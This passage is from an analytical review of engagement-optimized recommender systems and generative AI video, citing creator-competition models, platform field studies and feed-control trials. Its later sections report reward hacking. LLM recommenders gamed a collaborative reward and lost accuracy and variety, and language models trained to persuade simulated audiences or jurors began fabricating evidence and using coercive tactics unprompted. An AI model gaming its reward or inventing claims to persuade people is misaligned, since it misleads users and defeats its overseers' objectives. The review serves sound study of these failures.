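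Hron and colleagues prove that this game always has an equilibrium if creators can vary their output at random. If each makes a single item, there may be no equilibrium, and creators can keep adjusting to one another forever. Hron and colleagues also prove that with enough exploration, creators are close to an equilibrium when they all make the same item, aimed at the average user. With little exploration, creators look for niches and defend them. One might expect the reverse, since exploration gives unusual items more exposure. In simulations using data from 943 users of the film site MovieLens and 13,698 users of the music site Last.fm, creators bunched together at τ = 1, whether there were 10 of them or 100.

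So the ranking determines what people make even when they could make anything, as the skeptics say. But the model leaves out users' welfare and assumes that creators are equally skilled and perfectly informed. It also holds total attention fixed, and Hron and colleagues acknowledge that this ignores platforms' constant efforts to increase daily use. The two sides disagree partly about whether AI video will increase the hours people spend watching, and a model that holds total attention fixed can't settle that.

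Other models suggest that human creators do much less than they could. Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues (2023) prove in *Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems* that two standard learning algorithms, with typical settings, drive creators' effort toward zero over time. The algorithms adjust so slowly that the reward for good work arrives too late to justify the effort. Punishing creators for poor work restores their effort.

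*User Welfare Optimization in Recommender Systems with Competing Content Creators* (Yao, Liao and colleagues, 2024) simulates five creators and five users. The users would be best off with one creator each, but two creators end up competing for the user in the middle, and two other users have no creator. Yao and colleagues then gave more weight to poorly served users in a three-week test on a large short-video platform, and both engagement and the variety of content increased.

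If catalogs have gaps like these, they restrict what an engagement optimizer can show people, which counts against the skeptics. But filling the gaps might still be good for users, because they would value some of the missing items.

Chen, Li and Preuss (2026) find in *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* that the best strategy for an ad-funded platform includes recommending some content that viewers would be better off skipping, because exposure encourages creators to produce more. A generator doesn't need that encouragement, so replacing human creators with one could remove a reason for bad recommendations, even if the platform's objective stayed the same.

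### AI-made videos in competition with human ones

Shi and colleagues provide the best field evidence on what happens when AI-made videos enter a large catalog. They don't name the platform, which has over 400 million daily users, but several of them work at Kuaishou, and they cite Kuaishou's financial results when describing the platform's spending on AI. In early 2024, the platform gave creators in its Local Life channel a tool for making videos with AI. Between June 2024 and May 2025, about 35% of active creators used the tool, and videos made with it were about 30% of uploads.

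People who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't, so Shi and colleagues paired each new user of the tool with a similar creator who had not used it, based on factors including past uploads and views, followers, type of content and city. They also matched individual viewings by the characteristics of the viewer, the creator and the time of day, and videos by upload date and the creator's record. Most of the comparisons cover videos uploaded in April and May 2025.

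| Matched pairs | Number of pairs | AI compared with human-made |
|---|---|---|
| Creators | 2,497 | Typically 4 more videos in two months, with no typical difference in total views |
| Viewings | 47,288 | Valid-view rate 7.6 percentage points lower, full-view rate 2.7 points lower |
| Videos | 178,854 | Typically shown 59 fewer times in 31 days, with 90% of showings reached 2 days sooner |

A valid view lasts at least seven seconds, or the whole video if it is shorter. A full view means watching to the end. The AI-made videos averaged 21 seconds, compared with 41 for the others, which should have made them easier to finish, but viewers finished them less often. Creators who used AI kept up with their peers in views by uploading more, though a substantial share of their views still came from the human-made videos they also posted.

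The ranking algorithm appears to have adjusted to the extra supply. When the number of AI-made videos rose, the typical exposure of new ones fell over the following days. Exposure also fell as AI-made videos became more numerous relative to human-made ones, even after Shi and colleagues accounted for viewers' preferences. Viewers' overall depth of engagement barely changed. These are statistical associations over time, so some other change on the platform could have contributed. They fit the skeptics' account, in which many new items compete for the same attention and the ranking pushes down those that people don't watch.

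AI-made videos' share of exposure also depended on the algorithm's design. Shi and colleagues matched 4,735 pairs of viewers who had different versions of the algorithm. The share was about two percentage points lower with the version that relied on the reactions of viewers in general than with the version that relied on each individual's own behavior.

Extra supply can do harm even when attention is scarce. *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) assumes, without measuring the effect, that every additional AI-made item makes good content slightly harder to find. If this clutter doesn't bother users much, cheaper production raises total welfare. If it bothers them more, welfare rises at first and then falls as AI-made content spreads. The stable viewing figures at the Chinese platform suggest that the effect of clutter was small there, at least while the ranking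 was holding AI-made videos back.

The comparison of viewings has two weaknesses. A detector flagged 24% of a sample of supposedly human-made videos as AI-made, although it missed 31% of the labeled AI-made ones. If the human-made group included many AI-made videos, the real difference in appeal was probably larger than the measured one. The matched viewers had also watched very little, averaging about 14 minutes of human-made video in the preceding two weeks, compared with six to eight hours in the sample before matching. The result is therefore weak evidence about heavy viewers, who would be the main concern if AI video were unusually hard to stop watching.

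More basically, the study doesn't test a generator trained on viewers' reactions. Creators decided what to make, the tool helped them make it, and the platform ranked the results. The engagement objective affected which videos people saw but didn't directly influence how the tool generated them. The data also end in May 2025, before Meta and OpenAI opened feeds devoted to AI video.

### Vibes and Sora

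Meta launched Vibes, a feed of short AI-made videos, inside its Meta AI app in September 2025, and OpenAI's Sora app followed soon afterward, according to TechBriefly's *Meta confirms standalone Vibes app to compete with OpenAI Sora* (2026). In both, people made videos by describing what they wanted, then shared them. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that OpenAI hoped to start a social network around sharing these videos. Meta similarly said it wanted to let people create, discover and share videos with friends. Neither aim specifies what the ranking should maximize, so what happened to the apps is not evidence of how well feeds tuned for watch time work.

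Sora reached 100,000 downloads on its first day despite being invitation-only, and passed a million faster than ChatGPT had, according to Neowin's *OpenAI to shut down Sora app and APIs* (2026). Downloads peaked at about 3.3 million in November 2025 and fell to 1.1 million by February, according to figures from the analytics firm Appfigures in Ubergizmo's *OpenAI discontinues Sora* (2026). New downloads are a poor measure of how much time existing users spend on an app, but Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026) notes that users were also spending less money.

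On March 24, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was shutting down Sora (AP, 2026). It also closed the service that let other developers use the video model and dropped its plans for video generation inside ChatGPT, according to *Why OpenAI killed Sora* (Field, 2026). A deal in which Disney would have licensed more than 200 characters and invested $1 billion in OpenAI ended before any money changed hands.

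Vibes is harder to judge. In February 2026, Meta was testing a separate app for it and reported "strong early traction" but gave no specific usage numbers, according to TechCrunch's *Meta tests a standalone app for its AI-generated 'Vibes' videos*.

Sora's decline is some evidence against the view that people would find AI video irresistible, and it lends no support to The Algorithmic Bridge's prediction that young people might watch for 12 hours a day. However, a lack of public interest may not fully explain the closure. Engadget also links it to a change in OpenAI's strategy, and Neowin describes a shift of focus toward coding.

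These apps also differed from the optimizer Karpathy described. Sora's users wrote the prompts and other users browsed the finished videos, so the app still had a catalog, even though AI had generated everything in it. Even if a feed like Sora's is dull, that doesn't show how engaging videos from Karpathy's hypothetical optimizer could become.

### Evidence that could decide between them

A platform could test the disagreement by randomly assigning viewers to get either the best available videos from the catalog or videos from a generator trained on the same engagement score. It would record watch time and, some weeks later, ask viewers whether they were glad they had spent the time that way. It would need enough heavy viewers to report their results separately, since an average could hide serious harm to a small group.

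Skeptics would have good evidence if the generator, after repeated rounds of training, still couldn't hold attention longer than the best catalog items. If it could, but viewers were just as glad of the time they spent, the catalog would have been limiting engagement without protecting anybody. The case against generation would be stronger if viewers watched for longer than the catalog could hold them and later said they were less glad of the time they spent, especially if the same ranking objective had not produced that decline with human-made videos.

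A simpler test would be to train the creators' tool on valid views and then repeat the comparison of viewings. If the gap stayed at about 7.6 percentage points, that would suggest viewers' reactions are harder to optimize than Karpathy expects. If AI-made videos overtook human-made ones, the catalog would no longer look like the natural limit on engagement, but showing that passing the limit harmed viewers would require evidence about their welfare. In advertising, some companies already train generators on live clicks.

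## The case that generation allows better objectives

A catalog limits how far a system can pursue any objective, good or bad. In the simulation by Yao and colleagues, reordering the existing items could not have helped the two users without a creator. A parent looking for chess lessons in Welsh for a nervous eight-year-old probably has the same problem. A generator could write the lessons, and the parent could tell it what the child finds difficult, which clicks can't convey.

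Optimists hope that, with these two abilities, platforms can stop maximizing what people click on and start giving them what they ask for.

### The benevolent recommender

In *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems*, Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023) work through a thought experiment about an omniscient, omnipotent and benevolent recommender. They represent users and items as points in a space, where a shorter distance between a user and an item means the item suits the user better.

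An omniscient recommender can predict exactly how much every user would value any item, including items unlike any that exist. If it can only choose from the catalog, the best it can do is give each user the item closest to what they want. But its predictions can also be used to identify items missing from the catalog. Boutilier and colleagues call this "perfect market research" and compare it to product design, where a company surveys customers about possible features and then makes the combination that suits them best.

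An omnipotent recommender could act on this research by getting any creator to make any item. It would redirect a creator whenever some users would gain more than others would lose. Suppose four people want cooking videos at difficulty levels 1, 2, 3 and 9, and each loses one point of value for every level between the one they want and the nearest video. If one creator makes videos at level 2 and another at level 3, the total loss is 7 points, 6 of them for the person who wants level 9. Moving the second creator from level 3 to level 9 cuts the total to 2, although the person who wants level 3 now loses a point.

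A generator could reduce the loss to zero by making four videos, so nobody would have to give anything up for anyone else. Boutilier and colleagues say in a footnote that the idea of a recommender generating some content itself is not far-fetched.

They don't think this benevolence would work as a real objective. Adding up users' gains ignores fairness and what creators need to keep working. Value also builds up over months of use rather than coming from single items, and a real system can only estimate what people like.

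The last problem is worse for a generator because, to fill a gap, it has to predict how much people would value something nobody has made. Gao and colleagues found that reward models go wrong on outputs unlike their training data. The thought experiment also equates a good match with value to the user. If a platform learns its matches from clicks, it will find gaps in the supply of clickable content, such as the more deceptive items that the catalog lacked in the clickbait example.

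### Who gets the extra value

Even a platform that knows what its users want may have other people to please. Wojtowicz, Jain and Vincent (2024), in *Push and Pull*, model a platform that chooses what to show by maximizing

w × value to the user + (1 − w) × value to the advertiser

where w is between 0 and 1. An ordinary search engine ranks whole web pages, so the useful paragraph and the advertising beside it arrive together. A generative model can take pages apart and recombine the pieces, which gives the platform more options. The table shows an invented example in which a generator adds two options to a catalog of two.

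| Item | Value to the user | Value to the advertiser | Score if w = 0.7 | Score if w = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing product review | 6 | 2 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| Existing sponsored post | 3 | 6 | 3.9 | 5.1 |
| Generated answer, no advertising | 9 | 1 | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| Generated sales pitch | 2 | 12 | 5.0 | 9.0 |

With w = 0.7, the platform switches from the review to the generated answer, and the user's value rises from 6 to 9. With w = 0.3, it switches from the sponsored post to the sales pitch, and the user's value falls from 3 to 2. Generation raises the platform's score in both cases. The hopeful view therefore depends on the weight the platform gives its users, which generation doesn't change. Wojtowicz and colleagues add that better knowledge of a user helps the platform serve that person but also helps advertisers target them.

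### Asking people what they want

In a 2019 essay, Vendrov and Nixon argued that recommenders should aim for what users would want if they knew more and had longer to think about it. This is close to what the reflective self wants in the potato-chip model. They suggested letting people describe long-term goals in their own words, such as getting fit or seeing more of their friends, and having the system shift its recommendations slightly toward those goals. They also proposed a monthly summary of how users had divided their time between topics such as politics and education, where users could set the split they preferred.

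They argue for language partly because a sentence carries far more information than a click, and almost everyone can write one. They suggest, more tentatively, that language may also be better evidence of people's values, since people learn many of them through stories and moral claims.

They also saw a danger in this. A system that can reduce the anger in a feed can also increase it, and one with data on people's long-term goals could use that data to make a product more addictive.

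### What the controls do

Platforms' controls have moved toward this idea. Facebook's earlier "Show More" and "Show Less" buttons temporarily raised or lowered a video's ranking score, according to Social Media Today. Instagram's "Your Algorithm" instead lists topics a user seems to be interested in, based on past activity, and lets the user edit the list. Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*, reports that Instagram began testing it on Reels, its short videos, in October 2025 and extended it to the Explore page in April 2026 and the main feed in June.

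On October 13, 2026, Facebook began letting people type what they want to see. Users can add or remove topics, or write a request to a chatbot (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*). When they mark a post "Interested" or "Not interested", Facebook may ask what they liked or disliked about it. The changes apply to the main feed and Reels and take effect immediately.

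A large language model interprets the user's typed request, and Facebook combines the result with what it already infers from likes, comments, views and thousands of other signals, according to InternetUA's *Facebook дозволить власними словами налаштувати стрічку й Reels* (2026). Meta has not published a formula for how much weight the request gets relative to those signals, as Postoria's *Facebook's Your Algorithm* (2026) notes. So users can now change the system's estimate of their interests, but Meta has not announced any change in what the system maximizes.

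Meta also appears to value such controls partly for the engagement they produce. Meta said in *Finding and Sharing Reels on Facebook Just Got Easier and More Fun* (2025) that saving posts helps tailor recommendations, and that the more tailored experience had increased watch time. As in the potato-chip model, the increase could mean that the videos were better or that they were harder to stop watching.

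Facebook may also use what people type for advertising. *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025) describes a change to Facebook's privacy policy that covers prompts to Meta's AI features in general. It predates the feed prompts, so it doesn't show whether Facebook uses those for advertising.

### Trials of feeds that people describe in words

*Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative trial, which asked 400 people to describe a feed they would like. Half then answered questions from a language model about what the feed was for, which topics belonged in it and what made a post good or bad. The other half got written advice on the same points and revised their descriptions alone. The system built a feed from each description by searching up to 20,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. A language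 model removed irrelevant posts, then scored the rest against the description without considering likes or other engagement.

Each participant compared the feed from their first description with the feed from their second, without knowing which was which.

| How people wrote the second description | Preferred the second feed | No preference | Preferred the first feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview with a language model | 48% | 23% | 29% |
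| Written advice only | 33% | 37% | 28% |

After the interview, people liked 56% of the posts in their new feed, up from 50% in the old one, and disliked 22%, down from 28%. Popowski and colleagues attribute the improvement to closing an "articulation gap", in which people want a custom feed but don't foresee the choices it involves. One participant had asked for sports news and got mostly soccer. The interviewer asked which leagues mattered, and the next feed covered American football, basketball, baseball and mixed martial arts.

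Some feeds became too narrow, and participants complained of repetition. One who wanted *Star Wars* posts got unrelated ones after the interview, partly because too few suitable posts were available. A generator might fill this sort of gap. But another participant wanted news from northeast Ohio, and an invented report of a road closure would be no use to them. Generation can supply missing explanations, exercises and stories, but it can't replace posts that matter because they report a real event or come from a real friend.

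The trial measured what people liked in a single paid session, so it doesn't show whether they would have been glad of the feed a month later. A longer test took place on the homepage of a large online shop. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Recommendation Agent with Active User Commands*, built a system for the e-commerce company Alibaba that lets shoppers type commands while they browse. It treats a command such as "under $50" as a strict filter. For vaguer wishes, it calculates

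final score = match with the user's wishes and history − β × similarity to what the user rejected

where β sets the strength of the penalty. About 57% of the commands on the platform were negative, which suggests that people find it easier to say what is wrong with a feed than to describe a good one.

In a three-month A/B test, the frequency of negative feedback fell 0.71%, the variety of product categories people clicked on grew 1.44%, and the value of goods sold rose 1.40%. These effects are small, but they suggest a company can give users more say without losing money. They don't show that shoppers were happier with what they bought.

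A shop may be an easy case, because a shopper and a seller both benefit when the shopper finds the right lamp. In news, the reader's and the platform's objectives can conflict more sharply. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) compared feeds that young adults had arranged for themselves with one designed to maximize engagement. The self-made feeds had less in common with the engagement feed than random feeds did. A platform that followed these young adults' preferences would therefore have to rank news very differently, and might get less engagement.

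All these systems selected existing items. They provide some evidence that instructions in words can improve a feed, but no evidence that a generator following those instructions would make people better off.

### Why steering may not be enough

Vendrov and Nixon wrote that almost nobody used the detailed settings that platforms already offered, because managing them took too much thought. They gave no figures, but if only 3% of users wrote instructions, the default objective would still decide what the other 97% see. Describing preferences in words takes less effort than managing settings, but effort may not be the main obstacle. In *PILOT*, Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2025) had ten people try three sets of feed controls of increasing complexity. More controls didn't necessarily feel like more work, and being able to check and correct what a control had done mattered more.

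People can also adopt a feed someone else designed. Popowski and colleagues note that Bluesky has tens of thousands of custom feeds, some with tens of thousands of users. Sharing feeds lets many people benefit from one person's effort, but it doesn't help people with unusual wishes, who have the most to gain from a generator.

People who do give instructions may not describe what they would want on reflection. The young adults in the news study said they wanted politically diverse perspectives, but the feeds they put together had about as much content from across the political divide as the engagement feed. Either what they said or what they chose could be the better guide to what they would want on reflection. The interview in the Bluesky trial also seems to have changed people's standards, since those who were interviewed rated even their original feeds more harshly than the others did.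 What people come to want during a conversation depends partly on who asks the questions, and a company that profits from watch time could ask leading questions.

A generator optimized to follow instructions needs a score for how well it follows them, and that score is another proxy. Someone who asks for "funny posts" might get posts that a language model rates as funny. Surveys of how users fare could help check the score, but they are also proxies.

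The most likely compromise is that a company accepts instructions about topics but still ranks by watch time. Suppose a user asks for less politics and more woodworking. One video explains a joint in 5 minutes, and another delays the crucial step and keeps people watching for 14. The steered feed removes the politics and shows the second video. A generator with the same objective could make a third video that delays the step even longer and still meets the request for woodworking. A request to learn the joint in 5 minutes would be a harder test, because the platform could grant it only by giving up watch time.

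## Reward hacking with a fixed catalog and with free text

A video generator that learns to delay the useful step in a woodworking lesson could also learn to promise something the lesson never includes. In recent experiments with fixed catalogs, reward hacking made recommendations less accurate and less varied. In experiments with free text, some models began to make claims their sources didn't support.

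### Rising rewards and falling accuracy

Generative recommenders make the catalog case easy to study, because engineers can train them with the same RL methods they use for chatbots. *Reinforced Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a small language model to read a list of a shopper's past items and write the title of the next one. To stop the model from inventing products, its method, ReRe, blocks any continuation that doesn't lead to a real title. If the only titles starting with "blue" are "blue nitrile gloves" and "blue safety glasses", the model can follow "blue" only with "nitrile" or "safety".

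They compared four rewards. An exact-match reward gives 1 point for naming the item the shopper chose next and 0 for anything else. Another version adds a penalty for wrong items, which is larger for those the model ranked highly. A semantic reward gives partial credit for items whose descriptions resemble the right item's. A collaborative reward uses the scores of SASRec, an older recommender that has learned from many shoppers' histories which items tend to follow others.

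The semantic and collaborative rewards give partial credit because a single right answer among thousands of items gives a model little to learn from. But when Tan and colleagues trained on either reward, it kept rising while accuracy fell. The table shows how often the right item was among the model's top ten suggestions in two Amazon product categories.

| Reward used in training | Industrial and Scientific | Toys and Games |
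|---|---|---|
| Exact match with ranking penalty | 17.1% | 11.3% |
| Exact match | 17.1% | 10.9% |
| Collaborative score | 8.9% | 4.4% |
| Semantic similarity | 5.9% | 5.6% |

SASRec on its own got 10.9% and 5.8%, so the language model trained to maximize SASRec's scores made worse recommendations than SASRec did. Semantic similarity has a more obvious loophole as a reward. If a shopper's next purchase is a box of medium gloves, a model could recommend ten other boxes of gloves and score highly for all of them without recommending the right one.

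The exact-match reward has an advantage in this comparison because it is based on the same event that the test counts. The test also doesn't measure whether shoppers were happy with what they bought. Tan and colleagues show that a plausible score can diverge from people's next choices even when every output is a real product.

### The part of the score that ignores the user

In *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with SASRec's scores as the reward and counted how many different products ranked first for at least one shopper. The count fell from 1,317 to 837 in Amazon's Beauty category. In Sports, it fell from 840 to 169, so each top product ranked first for an average of 116 shoppers, up from 23.

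SASRec can make much more varied recommendations than this. When it ranked the whole catalog directly, it put 3,407 different products first in Beauty and 1,356 in Sports. The variety disappeared when a language model learned from its scores.

Li and colleagues split each score into two parts:

score of item i for user u = average score of item i across users + user u's difference from that average

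They estimated the averages from 4,000 shopping histories, then trained separate models on each part. They also trained a model on random numbers to check whether RL narrows recommendations regardless of the reward. "Hit rate" in the table is how often the shopper's next item was in the top ten.

| Reward used in training | Beauty: different top products | Beauty: hit rate | Sports: different top products | Sports: hit rate |
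|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before RL) | 1,317 | 8.51% | 840 | 4.73% |
| Random numbers | 1,313 | 8.49% | 840 | 4.76% |
| Exact match with ranking penalty | 1,659 | 8.76% | 788 | 4.95% |
| Full collaborative score | 837 | 8.43% | 169 | 4.18% |
| Item average only | 32 | 3.18% | 15 | 3.06% |
| User's difference only | 1,830 | 8.13% | 699 | 4.33% |
| User's difference, rescaled | 1,915 | 8.18% | 1,652 | 4.64% |

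Random rewards changed almost nothing, so RL alone doesn't explain the narrowing. Training on the item average left only 32 top products in Beauty and 15 in Sports. This is probably because a product with a high average earns a good reward whoever the user is, so training repeatedly pushes the model toward it, while only a few users push the model toward a niche product. The item average therefore contributes to the narrowing, but the experiment doesn't measure how much of the original drop it caused.

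To make this correction, engineers subtract each item's average from the score before training. They can then divide the result by the standard deviation of the item's scores across users. Here is an invented example for one shopper.

| Product | Score | Item average | Spread | After subtracting the average | After dividing by the spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gift set | 5.0 | 4.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
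| Curl cream | 4.6 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Nail file | 3.2 | 2.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The gift set has the highest original score, but nearly everyone gets a high score for it. Subtracting the averages puts the curl cream first. Dividing by the spread puts the nail file first, because SASRec gives most shoppers almost the same score for it and this shopper's is unusually high. Li and colleagues set a minimum spread so that the division doesn't magnify tiny differences.

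Both corrections made recommendations more varied, though they slightly reduced accuracy in Beauty. Making the KL penalty ten times as strong, a more familiar safeguard, did much less. It left 847 top products in Beauty and 192 in Sports, hardly better than the uncorrected reward.

More variety isn't always good for shoppers, since random suggestions would be extremely varied. The hit rate for shoppers whose next item was of middling popularity is better evidence of harm. In Sports, it fell from 1.23% to 0.54% after training on the collaborative score, and the rescaled correction raised it to 1.49%. In Beauty, it fell from 3.46% to 3.15% while the overall hit rate barely moved, so an engineer who checked only overall accuracy could easily have missed the problem.

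Narrowing matters even more when a generative recommender passes several hundred candidates to a separate ranker, because the ranker can't add a niche item that is missing from the list. *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (2026) describes this use.

Subtracting the average would not fix an engagement objective that is itself wrong. Suppose people watch a comedy clip for 5 minutes on average and a gambling video for 1, but someone trying to stop gambling would watch either for 6. After subtraction, the comedy clip scores 1 and the gambling video scores 5. The correction would favor the video that exploits this person's weakness, because it removes only the preference for things that appeal to everybody.

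### Notifications that have to match a video

Kuaishou, the short-video platform behind OneRec, also uses language models to write the push notifications that bring people back to its app. The company's human writers can produce only a few thousand a day, far too few to cover its new videos. *PushGen* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that automates this work. One model describes the video, and another uses the description to write several notifications in different styles, such as suspense, emotion or practical advice. A reward model then compares the drafts and picks the one it predicts will get the most clicks.

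The reward model learned from live tests in which small groups of users received different notifications for the same video. Keeping the video the same removes some misleading influences, such as the popularity of its creator. Given two notifications, the model correctly predicts which will get more clicks about 74% of the time.

The team also explored using RL to train the writing model on the reward model's scores. They worried about how strongly clicks respond to the names of idols and to specific numbers. People may have good reason to click on such details, since fans want to know when a video features their favorite singer. But RL could teach the writing model that names and numbers earn rewards even when they don't appear in the video. Bie and colleagues warn that the model would then invent facts, which they consider unacceptable in a notification.

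If a score overrates idols, a system choosing from a fixed catalog would recommend too many videos with idols in them, while a system writing free text can add an idol's name to a notification for a video about fishing.

Kuaishou postponed RL and kept a model trained on successful past notifications, then used the reward model to select among its drafts. In live tests, this system replaced messages written by a much larger language model, which made up about 85% of the notifications in question, and the click-through rate on that portion rose 14.08%. Across all notifications for videos from the public pool, whether written by people or machines, the rate rose 4.03%, and daily users rose 0.067%.

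This design doesn't remove the incentive to invent things. If one draft includes a false but exciting number, the reward model may well select it, but that selection can't make the writer more likely to invent another. The reward model accounts only for clicks, but Kuaishou also excluded notifications from the training examples if too many people abandoned the video quickly or reacted with dislike. This should discourage messages that promise more than the video delivers.

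Bie and colleagues had plenty of live data and thought the risk of invented claims serious enough to put off RL, but they publish no measured rate of such claims for either the system in use or the RL versions they explored. The 14% increase in clicks also doesn't show whether the notifications described the videos accurately.

### Training on simulated audiences

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, measured how a generator's claims changed when it was trained to please an audience. They used two open models with 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to turn product descriptions into sales pitches, candidates' biographies into campaign statements, and news articles into social media posts. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the source.

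GPT-4o-mini simulated the audience by playing 20 characters, who each read two drafts and chose the one they would buy from, vote for or like. El and Zou trained each model in two ways. One method taught it to imitate the drafts that most characters preferred, and the other also taught it to predict the characters' comments. GPT-4o then checked the texts that the models wrote about 1,024 products, candidates or articles they hadn't seen in training. The table gives the percentage of texts it flagged.

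| What GPT-4o looked for | Qwen: before | Qwen: preferred drafts | Qwen: drafts and comments | Llama: before | Llama: preferred drafts | Llama: drafts and comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Populist language in elections | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
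| Unsafe encouragement on social media | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |

The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media, comes from Qwen trained on drafts and comments. Its disinformation rate rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts to 49. The same training reduced Llama's rate from 7.78% to 5.53%, or from about 80 posts to 57.

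Each headline figure comes from one model and one training method, but the abstract pairs some figures from different models or methods. Qwen's 188.6% increase and 7.5% gain in engagement do come from the same training method. The 7.5% gain means that its posts won 57.5% of contests against those of the untrained model. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both are from Llama, but the sales gain comes from training on preferred drafts and the rise in deception from training on drafts and comments. For elections, the 4.9% gain in votes is Llama's, while the 22.3% rise in disinformation and 12.5% rise in populist language are Qwen's. El and Zou kept these figures in the abstract listed for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference.

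"Disinformation" also has a narrow meaning here, covering only numbers and other quantitative claims that GPT-4o flagged as missing from the source. For example, one trained model reported 80 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, when the article said at least 78. This test would flag a true number that the model had learned elsewhere, and it would miss an invented quotation. GPT-4o seems fairly reliable at applying this definition, since its labels matched human labels for 18 of the 20 social media posts checked.

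The results for disinformation were weaker when El and Zou repeated the experiment with a different simulated audience, described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Populist language and misrepresentation in sales increased again, but disinformation in elections did not change on average. On social media, Qwen's disinformation rate rose from 2.70% to 4.79% with drafts and comments but fell to 2.38% with preferred drafts alone, and Llama's fell with both methods.

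Before training, a model hasn't been exposed to either audience, so its rate should be about the same in both experiments. Yet untrained Llama had 7.78% of its social media posts flagged in one and 5.86% in the other. That gap is nearly as big as Llama's apparent improvement after training, so the improvement may be partly chance. Small increases elsewhere in the table may be too. For example, the 57.1% rise in Qwen's sales misrepresentation is about five more pitches out of 1,024. El and Zou averaged three runs of GPT-4o's checks, which shows how consistently it judged the texts but not whether a newly trained model would behave the same way.

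They tested one result on people. Participants compared sales pitches by Llama before and after training on drafts and comments, and chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to the 55.9% rate among simulated customers. The statistical test overstates the certainty because it treats the 925 choices as independent, although they come from 38 people judging 49 pairs of pitches. Participants judged only which pitch was more appealing, so the result supports the claim that training made the pitches more persuasive to people but doesn't test whether the pitches became less honest.

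El and Zou mention that real audiences might behave differently because they know things about the world and can punish a false claim. On the other hand, choosing the better of two drafts applies very little optimization pressure, a KL divergence of only about 0.2 nats by the best-of-n formula given earlier.

### Counting invented evidence

A later study, *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026), applied more pressure and found a much larger effect. It used a game based on criminal trials held at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. A language model plays the prosecutor and tries to persuade a juror, played by another model, to convict. The prosecutor gets a fixed list of evidence and three turns to speak. Its reward is the increase in the juror's stated probability of conviction, plus a small bonus for using the right format.

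The fixed list makes invented claims countable, because any claim the list doesn't support is a fabrication. The 1804 trial of Francis Smith, for instance, concerned a killing in Hammersmith, where rumors of a ghost had already alarmed the neighborhood. One example given of a fabricated claim is that nobody had reported seeing a phantom on the night of the killing.

Wei and colleagues trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters by RL for 100 steps, then tested them on 100 other trials. When a juror started with a 10% belief in conviction, the 4-billion-parameter model raised that belief by 49 percentage points before training and by 86 after. Fabrications rose from about 1 per trial to more than 6. The trained models also fabricated more when they played a seller describing a house or a nutritionist advising a patient, although they had not trained on those roles.

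The models lied without being told to. False information, misrepresentation and pressure on the juror were among the tactics most closely associated with a larger change in belief. Logical argument was also associated with it, but the reward didn't distinguish logical argument from the other tactics. Listing the forbidden tactics in the instructions reduced their use at first, but the models soon returned to them during RL.

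The fabrications weren't always deliberate. As training went on, the models became worse at recognizing invented claims when Wei and colleagues asked whether they were true. Extra training made the models almost perfect at spotting fabrications, but they used misleading and coercive tactics about as much as before. A penalty for each forbidden tactic cut the number of these tactics by more than half. With the penalty, persuasion improved by only about a quarter during training, and misleading tactics were harder to remove than coercive ones.

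This experiment differs from *Moloch's Bargain* in its objective, training method and measure of falsehood, so it isn't a replication. Changing a juror's mind also differs from holding a reader's attention. Another weakness is that the same model played the juror and judged which tactics the prosecutor had used. Still, the increase in fabrication is much larger than any El and Zou found, and it appeared in both sizes of model.

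### How far the contrast goes

Part of the contrast is true by definition. ReRe can't invent a product, however badly the reward goes wrong.

But a real item can still be dishonest. A catalog of human posts can contain false death tolls, fake miracle cures and notifications that promise a star who never appears, and a ranking system with a bad objective can show them to millions of people. The shopping experiments were unlikely to detect this harm because they tracked which products the model recommended, not whether the product descriptions were true.

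Free text can become narrow as well. A model trained on clicks might start every notification with a number, and a social media model might give every story the same angry tone. Bie and colleagues designed their system to produce several styles partly to avoid sameness. So narrowing and lost accuracy are not confined to catalogs, and the free-text studies would have had to measure both to rule them out.

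The studies differ in too many other ways for a direct comparison. The recommenders learned from scores based on shopping records, while the free-text models learned from simulated voters, customers and jurors. The language models in the two shopping studies mostly had 0.5 billion parameters, compared with 4 to 8 billion in the free-text experiments. Li and colleagues used RL, whereas El and Zou trained on the winners of two-way contests. None of these studies kept the objective the same and changed only whether the system could write something new. The free-text studies also didn't report how often a generator trained on live reactions made false claims. Work on ads trained on clicks and chatbots trained on approval might help fill that gap.

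The evidence supports a limited version of the claim that generation makes a wrong objective worse. A system that writes free text can earn reward by making up a new false claim, which a system limited to a fixed catalog can't do. The Old Bailey results show that RL can quickly teach a model to do this when the audience can't check the facts. They don't show that the total harm is greater than that of a ranking system with the same objective, especially one whose catalog is already full of falsehoods.

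### An experiment with the same objective

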